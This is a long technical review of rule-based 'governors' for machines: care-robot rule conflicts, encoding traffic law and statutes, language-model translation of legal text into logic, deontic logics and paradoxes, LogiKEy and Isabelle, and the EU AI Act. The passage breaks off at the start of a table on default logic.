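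Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds thirty seconds later. One rule requires a call within the next two minutes, and the other forbids any call during that time. Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to report a fire. But the shorter ban protects someone who refuses help from an unwanted call for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have preserved more of the user's autonomy.

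The fall rule has a worse fault. It forbids the robot to call for help unless the user assents, and an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot can't call in the case where help is needed most. Calinescu and colleagues repair this by applying the ban only if the user is responsive. The robot then needs a way to tell, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. But when they describe how the robot enforces the repaired rule, they write that it prevents a call unless the user assents. Taken literally, that would again stop the robot from calling for help for an unconscious user. This is probably just loose wording, but a programmer working from the description could build the faulty rule.

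Software can search for such faults. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) translate a rule set into logic and use a solver to determine whether particular combinations of events are possible. They tried this on nine projects, including a dressing robot, a hospital triage system and a drone that treats diseased trees. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The software then checked each project's rules in under a minute.

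| Fault | What it means | Genuine cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | The machine can never obey the rules together | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | The rules clash only in certain circumstances | 20 |
| Redundancy | Other rules already require what this rule requires | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules block one of the machine's purposes | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow behaviour that somebody wanted to prevent | 38 |

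These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 62. The software also raised six false alarms, all about insufficiency. Each of the 20 conflicts involved only two or three rules and arose only under a narrow set of conditions, so a human reader could easily miss it. In one, a robot had to keep a fallen patient company but was forbidden to do so once it had called for support. Both cases of over-restriction and eight of the conflicts came from a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention.

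This is good evidence that checking by hand isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the software finds everything important. The rule-writers were among the paper's authors, and nobody planted known faults to see how many the software would miss. The software can detect an insufficiency only if somebody has first described the bad behaviour to look for. The repairs also made the rule sets longer, since 60% added a rule and only 10% removed one.

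The tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, highlights the clauses responsible for a fault. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes how it turns the solver's proof into a diagnosis that people without technical training can read. Calinescu and colleagues pair it with a second tool, SLEEC-TK, which compares rules two at a time and examines the order and timing of events in more detail. SLEEC-TK can also test a model of the robot's design against the rules. In their example, engineers had let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it dealt with an emergency. The tool produced a sequence of events in which the user fell and the call for help came after the four-minute deadline.

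### Statutes and a traffic rule

Unlike the people who write a care robot's rules, someone who encodes a statute can't change a rule they dislike, because a legislature has already fixed the words. If they get the meaning wrong, the machine follows a rule that differs from the law. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*, call this the congruence problem. The vehicle's interpretation of a traffic rule must mean the same as the legal one. They encountered the problem while formalising part of Germany's road traffic act. It also matters commercially, because United Nations regulations require evidence that an automated driving system complies with local traffic rules.

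Consider a rule that drivers must stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. A coder could write it as a minimum gap:

gap ≥ vt + v²/2b − u²/2a

Here v is the automated vehicle's speed, t its reaction time and b its braking rate, while u and a are the speed and braking rate of the vehicle ahead. The first two terms give the distance the automated vehicle needs to stop. The third is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking.

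The required gap is easy to calculate, but the law doesn't specify the numbers needed to do so. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the automated one reacts in half a second. If both brake at the same rate, the gap must be 15 metres. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 metres per second squared and the automated one only at 6, perhaps because its tyres are worn, the gap must be 45 metres. If "brakes suddenly" includes hitting a wall and stopping instantly, the gap must be about 71 metres, even if the automated vehicle has good brakes and slows at 8 metres per second squared.

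The coder has to choose among these readings before the vehicle is on the road, whereas a human driver never has to choose explicitly and a court considers the question only after a crash. On a busy motorway, other drivers will keep moving into a long gap, so the longest gap isn't automatically the safest. When a driver moves in, the automated vehicle is too close to the car ahead through no action of its own. The coder must decide whether that counts as a violation and what the vehicle must do next. The duty to respond is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once the vehicle has broken another obligation, and some logics handle these badly.

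### Who decides what the law means

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* that every encoding of a law is an interpretation, and that only the courts can give an authentic one. Courts interpret only the provisions they need to decide the cases brought before them, so most of a traffic code has no authentic interpretation when the coder needs one.

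In practice, coders fill the gap, and they do it very differently. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Even when the researchers ignored differences of wording, the coders agreed on about half of the terms and 3% of the rules. After the coders settled on a shared vocabulary and tried again, agreement rose to 85% on the terms but only to between 26% and 53% on the rules. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from how the coders understood and structured the provisions.

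Two manufacturers could therefore encode the same statute in good faith and sell vehicles that behave differently. The natural remedy is for a public body to publish an official encoding. In Benzmüller and Lomfeld's proposal, regulators define a governor's rules. A court could still overrule the regulator's version, but every manufacturer would then have to make the same correction.

Lawyers would also have to be able to read the encoding to approve it. In *Law to Binary Tree*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2022) say that lawyers spend a huge amount of time learning to understand and write logical formulas. They propose that lawyers draw the law as a tree of yes-or-no questions instead. One question in their tree for Vietnamese wills is whether the maker of the will is a natural person. If the answer is no, the maker has no right to make a will. A lawyer can check such a tree line by line.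 If the questions can't be put in a consistent order, the law itself may contain a contradiction.

### Translation by language models

Encoding is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. They tested whether language models could do the work on the complaint-handling sections of Australia's consumer code for telecommunications, which experts had already encoded by hand as 52 rules. Each rule listed its conditions and marked its conclusion as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission.

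For example, the code allows a phone company to close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after following certain other clauses. A correct translation contains a general ban on closing complaints and a separate permission for each exception. One translation that Horner and colleagues discuss had all the permissions but no ban. With that translation, a governor that allows anything not forbidden would let the company close any complaint.

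The models received step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. The table shows how many of the models' rules matched an expert's rule in both its conditions and its conclusion. Precision is the share of a model's rules that matched, and recall is the share of the experts' rules that the model reproduced.

| Model and method | Rules written | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
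| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o with extra training on other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

The scores probably understate the models' accuracy. Some rules that the text supports counted as errors only because the experts had left them out. For instance, the experts omitted the code's requirement that the company explain its priorities to customers who want urgent treatment. The models also never mistook an obligation for a permission or a prohibition in these comparisons. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

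Still, no method reproduced more than 36 of the 52 rules, and some of the errors would be hard to notice in a running governor. The models kept giving the same fact different names. They used several terms for a complaint that the company can resolve within 15 days, where the experts used one, and one model produced 96 terms where the experts had 69. A reasoning program treats two names as two unrelated facts, so a rule that depends on one of them is unaffected by evidence recorded under the other.

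Cross-references failed in a similar way. When one clause allowed the company to close a complaint if it had complied with another clause, the models wrote a condition for that compliance, but nothing in their translation of the other clause could make it true. The program would run without an error message and never grant the permission.

Giving the models a list of the names they had already used made the results worse, because the models applied those names where they didn't belong. Horner and colleagues suggest adding a step to group and merge similar names. They left out rankings between conflicting rules because their sample contained few. For now, a model's translation is best treated as a first draft, and its value depends on how long an expert needs to find its faults.

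### From a word to a sensor reading

Even a perfectly translated rule depends on facts that the machine has to establish. The dressing robot's second exception applies when the user is "highly distressed". The design uses machine-learning components to detect distress from the user's speech and face. Such components typically produce a score, but the rule requires a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose the score at which the user counts as highly distressed.

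If the threshold is too low, the robot will open the curtains on undressed users who are merely annoyed, and if it is too high, the robot will refuse people in anguish. The threshold therefore determines how much weight privacy gets against distress, which the stakeholders spent two stages debating. Leaving that choice to whoever tunes the detector would be a mistake. The people who wrote the rule should at least see how often each error occurs at each setting.

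The same problem is more serious with a word like "combatant". A classifier might recognise 95% of fighters and wrongly flag 5% of civilians in a town where one adult in twenty is a fighter. Among 2,000 adults, it would flag 95 of the 100 fighters and 95 of the 1,900 civilians. Half of the people it labels as combatants would be civilians, even though it classifies 95% of the adults correctly. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the builder can't choose it sensibly without knowing how common fighters are in that town, and this may change from week to week.

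Many legal terms also refer to things that no sensor measures. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on their membership, their conduct and whether they are trying to surrender, and a camera can capture only some of this. "Reasonable" is even harder to measure, so a coder has to replace it with something measurable, like the braking rates in the traffic example. The machine then follows the replacement even where no court would call the result reasonable.

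When a reading is wrong, as with the farmer's truck that looks military on camera, the log will still show that the governor complied, so an investigator who checks only the reasoning will find no error. Designers can partly remedy this by allowing a reading to be "unknown" as well as true or false, and specifying a separate response for it. The rule about the fallen user failed because it allowed only two values for assent and counted silence as refusal. An "unknown" value doesn't help, however, when the detector assigns high confidence to a wrong reading.

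Readings also go out of date. Calinescu and colleagues observe that a person's consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot's sensors and controller work in fractions of a second. Users would find it unbearable to be asked for consent at every cycle, but a robot that asks only once may act on consent that has since been withdrawn. Someone must decide how long consent remains valid, and few statutes specify a period.

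### Open texture and judgement

A deeper objection is that no amount of care can complete the translation. General terms in law have clear cases and a margin where their meaning is unsettled, which the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. If vehicles must stop for an "obstacle", the rule covers a fallen tree and doesn't cover a leaf, but whoever wrote it may never have thought about a plastic bag or a flock of pigeons. A human driver decides such cases by thinking about what the rule is for, while a governor can only check whether they fit the definition its coder gave it.

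Critics of autonomous weapons add that following even a settled rule takes skill. The laws of war are abstract and form a hierarchy with other legal guidance. A soldier who receives an order has to recognise when a higher rule overrides it, which requires some grasp of the law as a whole. People do this without noticing, so they underestimate how hard it is. A second rule for applying the first doesn't remove the need for judgement, because someone or something has to apply the second rule too.

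Townsend and colleagues concede much of this. They quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They also agree with the philosopher John Horty that nobody has ever produced a satisfactory rule with all its exceptions built in. Such a rule would be too long to learn or use. They therefore treat the list of exceptions as permanently open and add new ones as people discover them.

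This is roughly how case law develops, and it works well when early mistakes do little harm. If a robot keeps the curtains closed when it shouldn't, it annoys somebody, and its developers correct the rule in the next version. But a weapon's first mistake may kill people, and correcting the rule afterwards doesn't help them. A judge can recognise an exception while deciding the case that calls for it, whereas a robot has to wait for an update.

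Another reply is to refer hard cases to a human, who has the judgement the rules lack. But the governor must first detect that a case is hard. It can do this when a reading is uncertain, when two rules conflict, or when no rule applies. If a rule plainly applies by its wording but gives an absurd result, as with the unconscious user, the governor can't detect the problem, so it applies the rule without referring the case.

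The most convincing reply is to use governors only where the range of situations is small. In a telephone company's complaints office, most of the terms already have definitions, the facts are in a database, and a clerk can correct a wrong refusal the next morning. Open texture remains, but unforeseen cases are rarer and do less damage. A private home is much less predictable, and a public road or a battlefield is even less so.

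Narrowing the setting makes the machine less useful, and some machines won't be worth building under those limits. Calinescu and colleagues accept this and recommend cancelling a project if the people involved can't find a stable combination of rules and capabilities. They count such a cancellation as a success for the method.

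## Choosing a logic that can express the norms

After a team writes its rules, it has to choose a logic, which determines what follows from the rules and the facts together. The obvious choice works while everyone follows the rules but can fail completely when somebody breaks one.

### A broken duty in the standard logic

Standard deontic logic is the best-known logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that Op means that p ought to be the case. An action is forbidden if it ought not to happen, and permitted if it is not forbidden. There are two main axioms:

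K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

Axiom K lets obligations combine. If you ought to pay for whatever medicine you take, and you ought to take this medicine, then you ought to pay for it. Axiom D excludes conflicting obligations. The logic also counts every logical truth as obligatory, which sounds odd but causes no problems by itself.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* tests this logic on an example from the EU's data protection regulation. A company must process personal data lawfully, for instance with the customer's consent. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them. The example adds a duty from outside the regulation, since the company's agreement with the customer obliges it to keep the data if it processes them lawfully. In the example, the company has unlawfully processed the data of a customer called Peter, and most people would conclude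 that it must erase them.

Let L mean that the company processed Peter's data lawfully, and E that it erases them. The example then becomes:

- OL (the duty to process lawfully)
- ¬L → OE (the duty to erase)
- O(L → ¬E) (the duty to keep)
- ¬L (what happened)

Since the company processed the data unlawfully, the duty to erase gives OE. By axiom K, the duty to process lawfully and the duty to keep the data jointly give O¬E. So the company ought to erase the data and ought not to, which contradicts axiom D.

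In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. The researchers demonstrated this with a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs), which found a proof that somebody ought to kill a woman called Mary, even though none of the rules mention her.

Dropping D would remove the contradiction but not the problem, because the proof about Mary didn't use D. For any statement X, "if E, then if not E, then X" is a logical truth, so the logic counts it as obligatory. Applying K twice, with OE and O¬E, then makes X obligatory too.

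A governor built on this logic could therefore prove that every action is both obligatory and forbidden. If it blocked whatever it could prove forbidden, it would stop the company's software from doing anything, including erasing Peter's data. If it allowed whatever it could prove obligatory, it would let the software sell the data. A single unlawfully processed record would also make the governor's verdicts on every other record worthless.

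A coder might notice that the rules put the O in different places and rewrite the duty to keep as L → O¬E. The contradiction then disappears, and the governor correctly requires erasure. However, the rules now imply that the company ought to have processed the data lawfully and also erase them, which nobody wanted. Rewriting the duty to erase as O(¬L → E) is worse, because that formula already follows from OL. It adds nothing, and the governor never derives a duty to erase. A careful coder could find a workable form for one small example, but in a long statute a bad choice might stay hidden until somebody breaks the relevant rule.

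### Other deontic paradoxes

Logicians call such failures deontic paradoxes and use them to test new logics. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) sorts the paradoxes by cause.

Ross's paradox arises because, in the standard logic, whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. If you ought to mail a letter, then you ought to mail it or burn it, because mailing it makes "mail or burn" true. An agent that burns the letter has then fulfilled one of its obligations. In Plato's dilemma, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but then her child needs to go to hospital. Most people think the emergency comes first. The standard logic cannot rank the two duties, so it makes everything obligatory.

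The fence scenario combines a broken duty with an exception. A cottage must not have a fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. The seaside rule is an exception, so a seaside fence is allowed in any colour. The white-fence rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because an inland fence remains a violation even if it is white.

Hatschka and colleagues warn that encoding a contrary-to-duty obligation as an exception partly loses the original duty. If a coder wrote that the company must process Peter's data lawfully unless it erases them afterwards, the company's software could process them unlawfully as long as it erased them later.

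### Obligations under a condition

Dyadic deontic logic repairs the data example by building conditions into the operator. O(q/p) means that q is obligatory given p. In a version called system E, by the logician Lennart Åqvist, a ranking orders possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, from better to worse. Then:

O(q/p) is true if and only if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds.

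If P means that the regulation protects Peter's data, the duties become O(L/P), O(E/P ∧ ¬L) and O(¬E/P ∧ L). A suitable ranking of worlds satisfies all three. In the best worlds, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps it. Below these are worlds where the company processes the data unlawfully but erases it, and lower still are worlds where it processes the data unlawfully and keeps it. In the researchers' test, the program found the rules consistent, and the obligation to kill Mary no longer followed.

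They didn't test whether the company has to erase the data, and the answer depends on which facts the governor includes in the condition. If the condition states only that the regulation protects the data, the best worlds are those where the company processed the data lawfully and kept them, so the logic implies that it ought to keep them. If the condition also states that the company processed the data unlawfully, the logic implies that it ought to erase them. Both answers are correct, but only the second helps Peter, so the governor must include every relevant fact in the condition.

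In system E, a duty that holds under one condition may also lapse when the governor adds an irrelevant fact to that condition, such as that today is Tuesday. A builder can prevent this by making the ranking of worlds transitive, so that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. The duty then survives any added fact that the norms did not already rule out under the original condition.

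A rival version by Carmo and Jones uses separate operators for what ought ideally to hold and what ought to hold now, given what can no longer be changed. Ideally, the company ought to keep Peter's data, but now that it has processed them unlawfully, it ought to erase them. This distinction suits a governor, which has to select its next action.

### Rules as procedures

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed, treats norms as instructions for getting from facts to obligations. They are neither true nor false. Each rule is a pair (a, b), read as "if a, then b". The simplest version calculates the obligations from a set of rules N and a set of facts A as follows:

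out(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

Cn adds to a set everything that follows logically from it. The procedure takes the facts and their consequences, collects the conclusion of every rule whose condition is among them, and adds the consequences of those conclusions. For Peter's data, it yields the duty to process lawfully and the duty to erase, but not the duty to keep, because lawful processing is not among the facts.

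The builder still has to pick the right version, because some versions feed the obligations back in as if they were facts. "Processed lawfully" would then contradict "not processed lawfully", and from that contradiction everything would follow again.

Defeasible deontic logic is also based on rules, but each rule holds only by default, and a priority order settles conflicts. A conclusion stands if an applicable rule supports it and stronger rules defeat every applicable rule against it. A special connective handles broken duties:

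P ⇒ L ⊗ E

Defeasible deontic logic can express a rule such as "if the regulation protects the data, the company must process them lawfully, and a company that fails to do so must erase them." According to Hatschka and colleagues, it is the only deontic logic that handles defeasible rules and also has efficient tools. Without quantifiers, its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the rules. Horner and colleagues had language models translate Australia's telecommunications code into this logic, and a supervisor uses it to check the moves of a learning agent in the game Pac-Man.

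### Norms as penalties

Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and a solver finds sets of conclusions that fit them. They write most duties as weak constraints, which the solver may violate at a price. For example, a duty to do o when condition c holds becomes:

:~ -O(o), c. [w:l]

If c holds and o is not obligatory, the solution incurs a penalty of weight w at level l. The solver minimises penalties at the highest level first. In Plato's dilemma, the duty to help the child has level 3, the duty to meet the friend has level 2, and a hard rule excludes doing both. In the only remaining solution, the parent must help the child.

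The weights also let several small duties add up. If three duties at the same level have weight k each and a rival duty has weight 3k, the three together count as much as the rival. To handle an exception, the programmer adds a condition that the exception does not apply. To handle a broken duty, the programmer penalises solutions in which the agent breaks the original duty and the backup duty is not in force.

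The encoding rejects any solution in which the agent leaves an obligation unfulfilled, so a duty the agent can't fulfil disappears from the solution and only the penalty remains. In Plato's dilemma, for example, the solution doesn't show that the parent still owes her friend an apology. A builder who wants auditors to see broken duties would have to record them separately.

The table compares the repairs with the standard logic.

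| Logic | Exceptions | Broken duties | Use at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | No | No | Tools exist, but a violation can make every verdict worthless |
| Dyadic deontic logic | Partly, through the ranking of worlds | Yes | A procedure that always finishes exists for system E without quantifiers, but it may be slow |
| Input/output logic | Only in more elaborate versions | Yes, in suitable versions | Few tools |
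| Defeasible deontic logic | Yes, through priorities | Yes | Fast without quantifiers |
| Answer set programming with weak constraints | Yes | Yes, but the original duty disappears | Mature solvers that always finish on a finite problem, though not always quickly |

Defeasible deontic logic and answer set programming look like the best candidates for a governor that has to respond in a fraction of a second. Neither has a built-in way to represent belief or agency, so a builder whose norms depend on those has to add one by hand or choose another logic.

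### Defining one logic inside another

To compare logics, a builder would normally need a separate theorem prover for each, and writing one takes a lot of skilled work. LogiKEy avoids this by defining every logic inside higher-order logic, whose quantifiers range over properties and functions as well as ordinary objects. Existing provers for higher-order logic then work for all these logics.

The trick is to treat a sentence as a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. An operator on sentences is then a function too. For example, the definition of "possibly" is:

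◇ = λφ. λw. ∃v. (R w v ∧ φ v)

Each λ introduces an input. The operator takes a sentence φ and a world w, and returns true if φ is true in some world v that is accessible from w (written R w v). If the accessible worlds are those where everyone does their duty, "possibly" means "permissibly". A sentence is obligatory if it is true in all of those worlds. To get standard deontic logic, the builder assumes that every world has at least one accessible world, and axiom D follows.

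System E takes about 30 lines of code in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive proof assistant. Isabelle can pass a question to automatic provers and to Nitpick, a program that searches for small examples in which the premises are true and a conclusion is false. If a prover shows that the norms forbid an action, the governor should block it. If Nitpick finds an example in which the norms hold and the action is not forbidden, the norms do not imply a prohibition. If a prover times out, it has shown neither. In the test of system E, the provers timed out while looking for a contradiction, but Nitpick found an example showing that the rules were consistent.

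*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* divides the work into three layers. The bottom layer contains logics and combinations of logics. The middle layer contains legal and ethical theories written in them, such as the data protection rules. The top layer contains applications, such as a governor for a car or a smart home. A failure in one layer can require the builder to change a lower one. For example, the contradiction about Peter's data led the researchers to replace the logic, which also required rewriting the rules to use the new conditional operator.

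The builder must also show that each definition is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. There is such a proof for system E. A proof on paper doesn't rule out bugs in the code, so the method also requires tests. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor used LogiKEy to encode how courts balance competing values.

### Encoding an ethical theory

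A harder test of the method was the philosopher Alan Gewirth's moral theory. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. They need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so they must regard these as necessary goods and claim a right to them. Since the same reasoning applies to everyone who acts for a purpose, they all have this right. He called this conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency.

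In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) extended Carmo and Jones's logic to express this argument. They added quantifiers and a treatment of words like "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. The claim that an agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose quantifies over purposes. They represented purposes the same way as sentence meanings, so an ordinary logic that quantifies only over objects could not express the claim directly.

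Nitpick found an example with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the axioms are true, so the axioms are consistent. Isabelle then verified the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. That time doesn't include the work Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did to define the concepts, choose the logics and break the argument into steps, though automated tools suggested some of these.

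They also had to supply premises that Gewirth had left unstated. One is that agents ought to pursue, where possible, whatever they necessarily regard as good. Another replaces "ought" implies "can" with the principle that if something ought to happen, it ought to be possible. A third is that somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state is no longer possible.

The first of these moves from valuing something to having an obligation, which many philosophers would dispute. The premise about interference holds in both directions, which has a stranger consequence: if an incurable illness makes a patient's well-being impossible, the premise implies that somebody is interfering with that well-being. The computer can't detect this kind of mistake, since the axioms are consistent and the conclusion follows from them. But a reader can find the premise and object to it, because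 it is now explicit.

### Which logics the EU AI Act needs

A governor for legal rules needs a logic that fits real statutes, which are less tidy than the data example. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) read the EU's main law on AI several times to find its logical features, then tried to encode some of them with LogiKEy.

| Feature | Example from the Act | Suggested logic | Result |
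|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition, permission | High-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements | Standard deontic logic | Worked |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | A provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that falls short | Carmo and Jones's logic | Worked |
| Duties of particular agents | Providers must have a quality management system | Logic of agency | Serious difficulties |
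| Belief | A duty arises if a provider has reason to think its system falls short | Logic of knowledge and belief | No test |
| Time | Importers must check a system before placing it on the market | Temporal logic | No test |
| Exceptions | A ban on live biometric identification for law enforcement lifts where strictly necessary for listed aims | Non-monotonic logic, which can withdraw conclusions | No test |
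| Vagueness | "To the extent to which" | Fuzzy logic, which has degrees of truth | No test |

The analysis doesn't count how often each feature occurs, so it can't show how much of the Act a simpler logic would cover. Some of the features may also be expressible in a simpler logic than it suggests. For example, it lists "at a minimum" as vague, but that phrase sets a lower limit, which can be expressed without degrees of truth.

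Agency was the hardest concept to handle in the tests. Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded a logic in which agents see to it that something happens over time. The provers confirmed most of its axioms and refuted none, but Nitpick found no example showing that the axioms were consistent. The logic presumably requires infinitely many worlds or moments, and Nitpick searches only finite examples.

They also tried adding agents to Carmo and Jones's logic. A version with a separate obligation operator for each type of agent could handle broken duties, and Nitpick found examples with up to two worlds. A more flexible version could express duties for groups of agents with shared characteristics, but it struggled with broken duties and was harder to check, since Nitpick found no examples with more than one world.

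A single sentence of the Act often combines several features. For example, Article 20 applies to a provider that has placed a high-risk system on the market and has reason to consider that the system does not conform. This condition involves a particular agent, an earlier event, a belief and a possible breach.

The test encoding leaves out the provider's belief and requires a report to the authorities whenever a high-risk system in fact fails to comply. A governor that followed this rule would derive a duty to report defects that nobody could have known about, but no duty when a provider had good evidence of a defect that turned out not to exist. The prover gave the expected answers, but for a simpler rule than the one in the Act.

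### Testing logics with a language model

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) measured how much the choice of logic matters when a language model translates text into logic. They wrote or adapted 103 small cases, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking the two. A model translated each case, and Isabelle checked whether the conclusion followed. If it didn't, the model received the failed step and could revise the explanation up to three times.

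They repeated this with four logics and two models, GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model. First-order logic has quantifiers over objects but no operator for obligation, so the models had to express duties with ordinary predicates. Each cell in the table lists the GPT-4o figure first and the DeepSeek figure second.

| Logic | Successes, all 103 cases | 47 bioethics cases | 10 common-sense cases | Average time per success |
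|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 40% / 43% | 13% / 15% | 80% / 90% | 104 s / 109 s |
| Standard deontic logic | 78% / 77% | 77% / 68% | 50% / 70% | 59 s / 65 s |
| System E | 51% / 60% | 38% / 53% | 60% / 70% | 65 s / 69 s |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 75% / 61% | 83% / 66% | 50% / 40% | 50 s / 60 s |

In bioethics, every logic with an operator for obligation did far better than first-order logic. This is good evidence that translation is easier when the logic has concepts that match the text. First-order logic had the highest success rates on the common-sense cases, but there were only ten of them, so each case changes a success rate by ten percentage points.

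The models also had more chances to make mistakes in more expressive logics. With DeepSeek, 19% of cases in Carmo and Jones's logic produced syntax errors, compared with 4% in first-order logic. For GPT-4o the figures were 6% and 3%.

The standard logic came first overall, even though it handled the example of Peter's data badly. Farjami and colleagues have no category of cases for broken duties, so they hardly tested the logic's main weakness. A benchmark drawn from the AI Act could well produce a different ranking.

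A valid explanation can also depend on a premise that the language model added. In one case, a feverish, confused patient refuses a simple life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to be proved is that you ought to treat them. Three of the logics never produced a valid explanation. With Carmo and Jones's logic, GPT-4o added a premise that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence, and the conclusion then followed. The premise is plausible, but the model supplied it because the proof needed it. If a governor's language model could add premises like this during operation, it might find a valid justification for nearly anything. A person should approve such premises before the governor uses them.

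### Speed and guaranteed termination

Many AI researchers object to higher-order logic because it is undecidable: no program can determine in finite time, for every sentence of the logic, whether it is valid. A thorough enough search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but the search may never end if there is none. This is a problem for a governor because it has limited time to determine whether an action, such as braking, is permitted.

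*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* replies that higher-order logic contains decidable parts. When a builder embeds a simple logic, its decidable questions translate into one of these parts, and Isabelle can pass them to specialised solvers. The paper also reports that undecidability rarely caused problems in its case studies. The prover found the contradiction about Peter's data within a few milliseconds.

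This answers the objection that higher-order logic makes every question hard, but it doesn't show that a governor will meet its deadlines. A decidable problem can still take longer to solve than the machine has. Decidability is also no longer guaranteed once the builder adds features outside the decidable part, and being able to add them was the reason for choosing higher-order logic. The data example was tiny, with a handful of rules, two people and two items of data, and the researchers describe it as only a first step in assessing the method.

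A builder should therefore use the least expressive logic that still gives the right answers on the cases that matter. If the rules don't involve belief, a logic of belief only slows the governor down. However, removing belief from a rule that depends on it, as in the encoding of Article 20, makes the governor faster but causes it to check the wrong condition.

### From the workbench to the machine

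LogiKEy is mainly a workbench for designing and testing theories. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* claims to demonstrate reasoning about broken norms "at run-time", but its experiments ran in Isabelle's interactive interface, and it leaves deployment in cars, homes and robots to future work.

When a decision can wait, a governor could plausibly call the workbench's tools directly. If a company's agent asks to delete a customer database, for example, a minute's delay does little harm. The governor could run a prover and a counterexample finder at the same time and act on whichever finished first. If neither finished, it would need a default. Permitting the action because the prover had not shown it to be prohibited would be dangerous, since the hardest cases are the most likely to time out.

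For fast decisions, the builder could calculate the verdicts in advance, so that the robot only has to look them up. Suppose a home robot's rules depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, which gives about a million combinations. A workbench that took a twentieth of a second on each would finish in under 15 hours. With 30 facts, it would take more than a year and a half. If the rules apply to an unlimited number of people or records, no table can cover every case.

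The remaining option is to use the workbench to find a theory that gives the right answers, then rewrite that theory for a faster engine, such as an answer set programming solver. This extra translation can introduce errors, which the builder can look for by running both versions on the same test cases. The tests should include many cases in which somebody has already broken a rule.

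## Settling conflicts within one body of norms

Several of the logics above can use a ranking of rules, but somebody has to supply it. When all the rules come from one authority, lawyers rely on three traditional maxims. A higher rule prevails over a lower one, as a constitution does over a statute. A later rule prevails over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. A governor can apply the maxims about rank and date if it has a record of who issued each rule and when. It can test specificity by checking whether one rule's condition implies the other's.

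The maxims can give opposite answers. Suppose a hospital board decided in 2019 that robots carrying blood for transfusion must use the staff lift, and in 2025 that robots must stay out of it. The board issued both rules, so neither is higher. The ban is later, but the blood rule is more specific. Lawyers usually presume that a later general rule leaves an earlier specific one in force, since a board that wanted to end a specific arrangement would normally mention it. But the presumption gives the wrong answer if the board passed the ban because a robot had spilled blood in the lift, and a governor can't determine that from the text of the two rules alone.

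Specificity cannot always determine which rule takes priority. If one rule covers robots carrying blood and another covers robots moving at night, a robot carrying blood at night falls under both, and neither rule is a special case of the other. A priority order based on the maxims will therefore often leave some rules unranked, and the governor's logic must be able to handle them.

### Rules that defeat other rules

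Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, sets out a logic that can do this. It starts from a set of facts, a set of defeasible rules, which Horty calls defaults, and a priority order. Because one rule's conclusion can trigger or block another rule, the logic tests whole sets of accepted rules, called scenarios. Within a scenario, a rule is binding if it passes three tests:

- **Triggered:** its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the scenario.
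- **Not conflicted:** those facts and conclusions do not imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
- **Not defeated:** no stronger triggered rule has a conclusion that contradicts its own.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. Horty adds a condition to exclude rules that support only themselves, such as "if A, then A".

Suppose the hospital ranks the blood rule above the ban. It also adds a new rule, ranked above both, that robots must stay out of lifts during a fire alarm. A robot carrying blood reaches the staff lift while an alarm is sounding. The table shows a test of the scenario that contains only the fire rule.

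| Rule | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
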